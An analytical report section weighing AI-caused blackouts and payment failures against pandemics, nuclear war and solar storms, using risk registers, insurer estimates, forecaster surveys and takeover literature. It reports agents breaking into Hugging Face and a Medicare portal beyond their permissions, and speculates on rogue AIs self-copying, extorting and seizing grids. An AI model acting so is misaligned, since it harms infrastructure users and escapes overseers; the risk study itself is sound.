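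*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) gives a pandemic the top grade for impact and a 5–25% chance in five years. A national power outage has the same impact grade but a low likelihood. On the guide's chart, severe space weather is in the same square as two digital disasters: disruption of data infrastructure and "digital resilience failure", which the government added after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. All three are one grade below the top for impact. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reports that in 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather at 5–25%. It expects such a storm to cause only local power cuts in Britain, which may be why a national outage is graded higher for impact.

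By this measure, a large digital failure is about as serious as a solar storm, but the digital rating is very uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the likelihood of a digital outage could range from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic.

The same grade can also cover very different death tolls. In the 2023 edition, the highest impact grade, 5, began at just over 1,000 deaths, while the pandemic scenario had about 840,000. At the death rate of New York's 2003 blackout, a week without power across Great Britain would kill about 5,000 people. Both disasters get a 5, although the pandemic kills roughly 160 times as many people.

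Deliberate attacks are hard to compare with accidents because the government assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five. A cyberattack with a 3% chance of happening in two years would fall in the 1–5% band. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be 1 − 0.97<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 7%, which is in the next band up. A bug that was just as likely to cause the same outage would therefore get a higher likelihood grade than the cyberattack.

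The main chart in an earlier edition showed an attack on the electricity system only as part of an average of several attacks on infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*. If the grid attack had an impact of 5 and three other attacks had impacts of 2, 2 and 3, the chart would show a 3, and a catastrophic attack on the grid would look moderate.

AI itself is not on the chart. The UK government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials must also consider how AI could affect each sudden emergency. This seems a sensible way to plan, since hospitals need generators in a blackout whatever caused it. But a blackout caused by an AI agent would add to the grade for power outages, and the chart would not show how much of that grade was due to AI.

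The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* (2026) ranks dangers by how severe its survey respondents expect them to be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Cyber insecurity and disruptions to critical infrastructure have separate entries, so respondents could reasonably have counted a blackout caused by an agent under any of the three. The 25-place rise reflects worry about AI in general, and the ranking doesn't show how much of that worry concerned power or banking.

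### Lloyd's and lost output

Lloyd's has estimated how much output the world would lose over five years in several hypothetical disasters. A war that disrupted trade would cost $14.5 trillion, a pandemic $13.6 trillion, the cyberattack on payments discussed earlier $3.5 trillion, and an extreme solar storm $2.4 trillion. The ranking does not account for how likely each disaster is.

An older Lloyd's study, the *City Risk Index* (2018), does account for likelihood. It estimates how much output 279 cities will lose each year, on average, to each of 22 threats, including solar storms. A market crash came first at $103 billion, a pandemic fourth at $47 billion and a cyberattack seventh at $37 billion.

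| | Pandemic | Cyberattack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the scenario happens | $13.6 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 3.9 |
| Expected loss a year in the cities | $47 billion | $37 billion | 1.3 |

The gap in economic loss between pandemics and cyberattacks shrinks from almost fourfold to about 25% when the estimates account for likelihood. Part of the change is due to the two studies defining the events differently and the second being published before COVID-19. Still, software comes closest to pandemics in economic loss, because a computer failure can stop a great deal of business without killing anyone.

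Neither study lists AI as a separate risk. The city index would count a crash set off by trading programs as a market crash, along with crashes caused by investors alone. The payments scenario is an attack, so it doesn't cover a bank's own software agent freezing payments by mistake.

### Which dangers get too little attention?

In 2014 GiveWell, which recommends charities, compared global catastrophic risks to find out where more donations would do the most good. It judged each risk by its importance, how much a donor could do about it and how many others were already working on it. The list included geomagnetic storms, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. A risk less deadly than nuclear war could therefore still rank highly if few people were working on it and donors could make progress.

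GiveWell was interested enough in geomagnetic storms for the economist David Roodman to investigate them further. In 2015, he concluded that the most alarming claims were probably exaggerated, but that the danger still deserved more attention than it got. Reducing a hazard can be a good use of money even if the hazard is smaller than people fear, provided almost nobody is paying for the cheap precautions.

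Attention from governments is also uneven. *What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of catastrophes, describes a 2020 study by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of existential threats. Nuclear war made up 69% of the explicit mentions, while AI got little attention. This imbalance has probably shrunk since then, because interest in AI has grown.

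Whether harmful software is a neglected problem depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Companies spend roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, so protection against hackers is hardly neglected, and much of that spending might also help against a stray agent. But if the problem is how a utility's own agent behaves when its instructions conflict, spending on it could be a tiny fraction of that amount, and nobody seems to have added it up. GiveWell's 2014 comparison doesn't help here, because it covered AI as a single subject and was made before banks and utilities used agents.

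### Does anyone estimate this exact risk?

No published ranking gives a probability that autonomous software in finance or electricity will cause large-scale harm while humans remain in charge. Some lists include parts of this risk. *What could go wrong?* describes a United Nations report that examined 302 hazards and chose ten that could grow into a global catastrophe, including infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices. The report treated AI separately, as something that could drive many dangers. It gave no probabilities that would allow a comparison with nuclear war.

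MIT FutureTech divided AI into 24 risks and asked experts how likely each was to cause harm at five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030. Unlike most rankings, its list separates AI systems that fail from those that pursue their own goals. But it doesn't separate failures in power grids from failures elsewhere, and it includes no pandemics or solar storms for comparison.

The closest estimate is in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate of the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming one happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035.

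Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Most of the 62% probability must also be for harm well short of a global catastrophe, because even with rapid progress, the median expert gave only a 5% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Subtracting one median from another is not exact, but the gap is too large for takeovers to explain.

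The 62% includes military accidents, vehicle crashes and deliberate attacks as well as infrastructure errors, so it is not the chance of a deadly blackout. The threshold is also low, so an infrastructure error that killed 50 people would count as much as one that killed 50,000.

A 62% chance over about 24 years is roughly 4% a year. If the average event killed 1,000 people, it would cause about 40 expected deaths a year, compared with 300,000 for pandemics. The average event would have to kill more than 7 million people to match pandemics. Harm from AI could therefore rank above nuclear war in likelihood, but it would rank far below it in expected deaths unless the severe cases are much worse than any known blackout.

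The table brings these sources together. A dash means the source gives no figure for that danger, or none that fits the measure. "Covered" means the source includes the danger, but the table shows no figure for it.

| Source | What it measures | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Solar storm | AI or software | Non-takeover harm separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Chance of killing 10% of humanity by 2100 | 1% natural, 0.8% engineered | 4% | – | 2% | No |
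| 2022 tournament, experts | Same | 0.85% natural, 3% engineered | 8% | – | 12% | No |
| 2026 survey, experts | Same | – | – | – | 2% to 10% | No |
| 2026 survey, experts | Chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | – | – | – | 62% | Mostly, but not by sector |
| Ord | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | 0.01% natural, 3% engineered | 0.1% | – | 10% | No |
| 2008 poll | Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.05% natural, 2% engineered | 1% | – | 5% | No |
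| RAND | Evidence on six threats | Covered | Covered | – | Covered | Described, no figure |
| UK register | Chance of a national emergency in five years | 5–25% | – | 5–25% | 1% to over 25% for a digital outage | Listed by effect, not by cause |
| Lloyd's scenarios | World output lost over five years | $13.6 trillion | – | $2.4 trillion | $3.5 trillion for a payments attack | Attacks only |
| Lloyd's city index | Expected loss a year in 279 cities | $47 billion | – | Covered | $37 billion for cyberattacks | Attacks only |
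| GiveWell | Promise for donors | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | No |

The solar storm column is mostly empty because forecasters and philosophers usually ask about extinction, which an ordinary solar storm would not cause. The gaps for software would be easier to fill. The institute could ask its panel to divide the 62% by sector and by whether people would still be in charge afterwards, and to estimate the chance of 1,000 deaths, 100,000 deaths and so on. The answers would still be opinions, but readers could compare them with the figures for pandemics.

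## Is the main danger the direct damage or the disasters it could set off?

A week-long blackout directly kills far fewer people than a nuclear war, but it is a greater danger if it also makes a war more likely. Chin calls a harm that grows out of an earlier harm a second-order effect, and notes that writers on AI often neglect such effects. Some researchers think societies can absorb most of what software might do to them, while others worry about the wars or collapses it could lead to. Still others think all of this matters less than a takeover.

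### Damage that society can absorb

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They expect accidents and misuse, and recommend *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

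The software engineer Ian Duncan has similar priorities but is less calm about them. Duncan (2026) writes in *Who Owns the Machines?* that the risk worth worrying about is cheap, AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure, not a rogue superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AI's benefits justify accepting some harm.

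The record so far mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Power came back after every blackout described earlier, and markets reopened after every crash. But their optimism rests partly on critical industries being cautious about adopting new technology. That caution protects a utility from its own agents but not from other people's, which can enter its systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

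### Amodei's warning about swarms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that the direct damage will stay small. On September 12, 2026, he called on companies to slow AI development, as reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). One of his two reasons was the break-in at Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable swarm of agents, if similarly misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that, six to twelve months later, such a swarm might be able to seize control of "the entire internet" through a long-lived *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

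He worries about what a swarm might be able to do, but does not predict that one will do it. The period he named, March to September 2027, has not begun. He does not mention banks or power grids in the passage, although Free Press Journal reports that he warned in an earlier essay of disruption to financial systems and critical infrastructure.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts disagreed about the warning. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars in damage today, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible, because it consists of so many different networks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute points out that a swarm needs AI models and computing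 power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run. AI companies can cut off agents that use their commercial models, and attackers who run open models have to pay for the computers.

Cost may not be much of an obstacle. A typical run in AISI's test cost $168, so attacking a million company networks at that rate would cost $168 million. That is too much for most criminals but not for a government, and agents running on stolen computers would not have this expense. The financial part of Amodei's warning is also easier to believe than the part about the entire internet. Damage of $200 billion would be about 14 times what the much simpler WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused in 2017.

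### Blackouts as a risk factor

Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, from *The Precipice*, is a way to measure indirect harm. A factor's contribution is the existential risk we face now minus the risk we would face if the factor were as low as possible. His main example is war between great powers. Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if we knew the great powers would stay at peace. War between them therefore contributes more than one percentage point, more than most of the dangers on his list, even though such a war would probably not be an existential catastrophe itself.

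The same subtraction works for deaths. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 in 10,000 in an ordinary week, or about 0.5% a year, and that the war would kill a billion people, which makes 100,000 expected deaths a week. Suppose also that a blackout cuts off 90 million people for a week, which would kill about 7,000 of them at New York's 2003 rate. If the confusion made nuclear war ten times as likely that week, it would add 900,000 expected deaths, more than a hundred times the direct toll. The added expected deaths would equal the direct toll if the blackout made war only 7% more likely.

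These inputs are invented, but they show why people who agree about blackouts can disagree so much about their importance. Nobody can measure whether a blackout makes nuclear war 7% more likely or has no effect on it. The best we can do is look at how a blackout might lead to nuclear war.

### An outage mistaken for an attack

A software failure could start a war by mistake only if its cause stayed unclear for long enough that leaders acted on a guess. Such confusion is easy to imagine. The day after the Iberian blackout, a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, although the grid operator had found no sign of a cyberattack. An AI agent could add to the confusion because it breaks into systems with the same methods as human hackers. After Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems, it took four days for the company and OpenAI to work out that they were probably investigating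 the same event.

Officials would then have to blame a foreign state, which has also happened. In November 2011, an Illinois intelligence center reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a pump at a water utility. In fact, a contractor had logged in while on a family vacation in Russia. When most of Venezuela lost power in March 2019, President Nicolás Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but engineers mostly blamed years of poor maintenance.

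The next step, retaliation with force, seems to be the least likely. Venezuela did not attack the United States. Poland blamed a group connected to Russian intelligence for the attacks of December 2025 but did not respond militarily. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. But none of these cases involved a long national blackout during a military standoff. A government that already expected an attack might mistake the blackout for the start of one.

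Finally, the fighting would have to become nuclear. No blackout has led to this, but technical failures have caused nuclear alarms. Alan Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* (1998) describes one during the November 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. Sensors near American cities were supposed to show red for a nuclear explosion and yellow for a fault. Two were miswired and showed red, and a civilian emergency command center went on full alert. In May 1967, a solar storm jammed American early-warning radars, and the Air Force began preparing aircraft before its forecasters identified the cause. Both times, people used other information to rule out an attack. The American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on infrastructure.

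Better communication could stop this chain of events early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauds White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But a hotline helps only if someone knows an incident has happened, and OpenAI did not know for months that its agent had got into the Australian Medicare portal.

### When the power stays off

A long blackout could also grow into a larger disaster even if nobody was blamed for it. Water usually fails early, because pumps need electricity and storage tanks run low within a day or so. During Venezuela's blackout, which lasted about a week in many places, people in Caracas collected water from streams and a drain. Food then runs short as refrigerators warm up and shops sell out. In Venezuela, card payments also failed, and after years of extreme inflation few people had useful amounts of local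 cash, so many people without dollars could not buy food. Looters hit hundreds of businesses in and around Maracaibo. The links from a blackout to shortages and looting are therefore well supported, but the country did not collapse, even though it was already in a deep economic crisis and had more large blackouts that spring.

The evidence for nuclear accidents is more mixed. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A day after shutdown, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 13 megawatts, enough to boil away about 430 tonnes of water a day. After a month, it gives off about 4 megawatts, enough to boil away about 130 tonnes a day. Without electricity for the cooling pumps, the fuel can eventually melt. This happened in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, after an earthquake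 cut the plant's connection to the grid and a tsunami disabled most of its diesel generators.

A blackout alone probably wouldn't cause a nuclear accident, because it leaves the plants' backup generators intact. When Spain lost power in April 2025, its running reactors shut down safely and diesel generators powered their cooling. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine went without outside power for a month in the autumn of 2025 and avoided an accident, though its reactors had been shut down for years and needed much less cooling than one that had just stopped. American plants typically store about a week's worth of diesel, and since Fukushima the industry has kept portable pumps and generators that it can send to any plant. For an accident to happen, fuel deliveries would probably have to fail for weeks, or the software fault that caused the blackout would have to disable the generators too.

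Even a meltdown would be unlikely to turn a blackout into a global catastrophe. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. Several meltdowns at once would make a long blackout much worse, but most deaths would probably still come from the loss of water, food and medical care.

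### Can repeated shocks add up?

Both of these paths begin with one large failure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that many smaller failures could be just as dangerous. She contrasts *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI ends human control, with *accumulative* risks. In the second kind, AI gradually weakens a society through manipulation, insecurity, economic disruption and loss of trust, until a shock the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, the shock is a cyberattack on power grids.

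Damage accumulates when it happens faster than people can repair it. Suppose a country has 20 spare transformers, can buy four more a year, and uses eight after each attack. If attacks come every two years, the stock is back to 20 each time. If they come every year, the fourth attack uses the last spare and the country has only four when the fifth comes, even though the attacks have not become any worse.

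Kasirzadeh's argument has the least evidence on trust and political stability, which are harder to measure than damage to transformers. Societies also learn from shocks. CrowdStrike, for example, now releases its updates in stages, so a mistake like the one in 2024 should do less damage. Societies might learn less from a thousand failures with different causes, or the failures might come too quickly for anyone to act on the lessons.

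People could also lose control without any shocks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace people in the economy, government and culture until human influence is effectively gone for good. No AI would need to plan this. Institutions now serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would reduce that need. Blackouts could speed this up if utilities responded to each one by automating more and training fewer people to run the grid by hand. The result would be a takeover as this report defines it, even without an exact date.

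### The case for putting takeover first

People who think takeover matters more usually argue that it would be permanent. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that Altman fears losing control of our future. That fits his willingness to accept some harm, since people can recover from most harms but perhaps not from that one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years. MIRI thinks that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. If this is right, even the worst blackout is a minor concern by comparison.

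Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that developing AI as fast as possible would carry a roughly even chance of takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes his estimate of "maybe 20 percent" that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. That figure includes "collateral damage" as well as death and enslavement, so it is not purely an estimate of takeover.

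Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the two outcomes more clearly by estimating the chance of each step towards a permanent takeover by 2070. His original figures imply a 13.5% chance that AI systems seek power in ways that do high-impact damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. He gave a 40% chance that this would then lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. That implies about a 5.4% chance of disempowerment and an 8.1% chance of enormous damage without it. The original figures therefore make a disaster that leaves people in control more likely than a takeover, though the damage could fall anywhere in the economy. He later raised his overall estimate for takeover to more than 10%.

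The dispute over which danger to prioritize would matter less if the same measures worked against both. Preventing agents from changing their own permissions probably would, but some measures address mainly one danger. Spare transformers would do little against a takeover, and a treaty limiting superintelligence would not correct a bad relay setting.

Smaller disasters could also change the chance of a takeover. A government might respond to a blackout by giving faster AI systems more control of the grid, or by restricting them. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for the second, more hopeful possibility, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development and to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic.

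### Half of a 12% risk

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk that the focus on takeover leaves out. It gives a 12% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, assuming that people develop AI as capable as human professionals at all cognitive work by 2070. It attributes about half of that chance to catastrophes that do not involve losing control of an AI system.

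| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 38% | Metaculus, a forecasting website |
| Such a catastrophe comes from AI | 46% | Metaculus |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 17% | 38% × 46% |
| AI of this kind exists by 2070 | 65% | A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra |
| AI catastrophe if it does | 26% | 17% ÷ 65% |
| Share of AI catastrophes that involve loss of control and are permanent | 22% | The essay's own guesses |
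| Share that do not involve it and are permanent | 23% | The essay's own guesses |
| Existential risk with loss of control | 5.7% | 26% × 22% |
| Existential risk without it | 6.0% | 26% × 23% |

The guesses in the lower rows come from a tree of 16 possible futures, which differ in how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates and whether AI is aligned. The essay gives each branch a single probability instead of a range, and acknowledges that this could hide enough uncertainty to overturn the result. The Metaculus inputs are no more certain. If we replace the 38% with the 9% that the median superforecaster gave in the 2022 tournament, the risk without loss of control falls from 6% to about 1.5%.

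The 6% is also a poor guide to software failures. It covers catastrophes in which people misuse AI they still control, and the essay concentrates on engineered pandemics and nuclear war. An agent that blacked out a country before anyone could stop it would count as a loss of control and so fall outside the 6%, even if people removed it the next day. When a commenter pointed out that the analysis ignored cybersecurity, the reply was, "I don't think we've actually thought about this." The essay makes a fair case that takeover is not the only way AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but it barely covers banks or power grids.

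### What could a rogue AI force people to do?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks people should stop treating loss of control as all or nothing. In a post that Welborn (2026) reproduces in *Demons in the Walls*, he predicts that within a few years there will be many *rogue AIs*, systems that copy themselves and gather money or power outside anyone's control. He thinks a model close to today's best could already rent a server and pay for it with freelance work. But he asks what coercive power rogue AIs will actually have, and guesses that the outcome will be nowhere near as catastrophic as people predict, because rogue AIs will have to compete with AIs that serve human interests and may face coercion themselves.

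ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* replies that controlling essential software is itself coercive power. A swarm of agents could, for example, interfere with money transfers, the electric grid or air traffic control.

This reply shows how a rogue AI could do damage, but to coerce anyone, it must also threaten that damage and convince the victim that paying will prevent it. Criminals regularly do this with ransomware. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major American fuel pipeline after an attack on its office computers, and it paid the attackers about $4.4 million. So an AI could probably extort money from a company.

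Forcing a government to give up power would be much harder. The AI would have to keep its access while thousands of people tried to remove it, and each threat it carried out would reveal something about where it was hiding. Crews who can run substations by hand, as they did in Ukraine, would take away much of its leverage. Payments may be more exposed, since staff can't process a country's card transactions by hand. Such an AI could do enormous damage without gaining lasting control over what people decide.

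Other researchers also describe loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade it by how severe it is and how long it lasts, and distinguish cases people can still contain from those they cannot. The Institute for Security and Technology has its own scale, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the incidents from the summer of 2026, none of which involved coercion, at Level 2.

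### Would a power-seeking AI protect the grid?

An AI that wanted political power would also need electricity. The philosopher Adam Bales counts control over energy-generating technologies as a form of power because it is useful for many goals (Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*). An AI that destroyed the grid would shut down its own computers, and until robots could run power stations, it would need living, paid and reasonably healthy people to run them. Achiam's freelancing AI would also need working banks. If this is right, blackouts should come mainly from errors, from agents with narrow goals, and from people who direct agents to attack.

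The argument works best against a worldwide blackout. Suppose an AI's computing capacity is split equally among 20 regions with separate grids. Blacking out one region would remove at most 5% of that capacity, and less if the AI's data center there had its own gas turbines. The AI might accept that loss to stop the people in that region from shutting it down everywhere.

An AI that expected people to switch it off within the hour would also have little reason to protect the grid. Agents don't always try to survive, either. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". An agent like that might cut the power to its own server if its task required it.

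A power-seeking AI could also cause a blackout by mistake. It might take over a utility's control system to protect its own electricity supply, then set the voltage limits wrong. If many rogue AIs shared a grid, each might leave protecting it to the others. Data center owners in Virginia created a similar problem when they chose settings that suited their own computers but together put the grid at risk.

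An AI's dependence on electricity is a good reason to doubt that it would deliberately black out the world before it could manage without people, but a much weaker reason to expect it to spare any particular city. For now, it still seems right to conclude that blackouts will come mainly from error, narrow goals and human direction, mostly because those are the causes we have seen. No AI is known to have tried to seize power over a country, so there is no evidence of how one that did would treat the grid.
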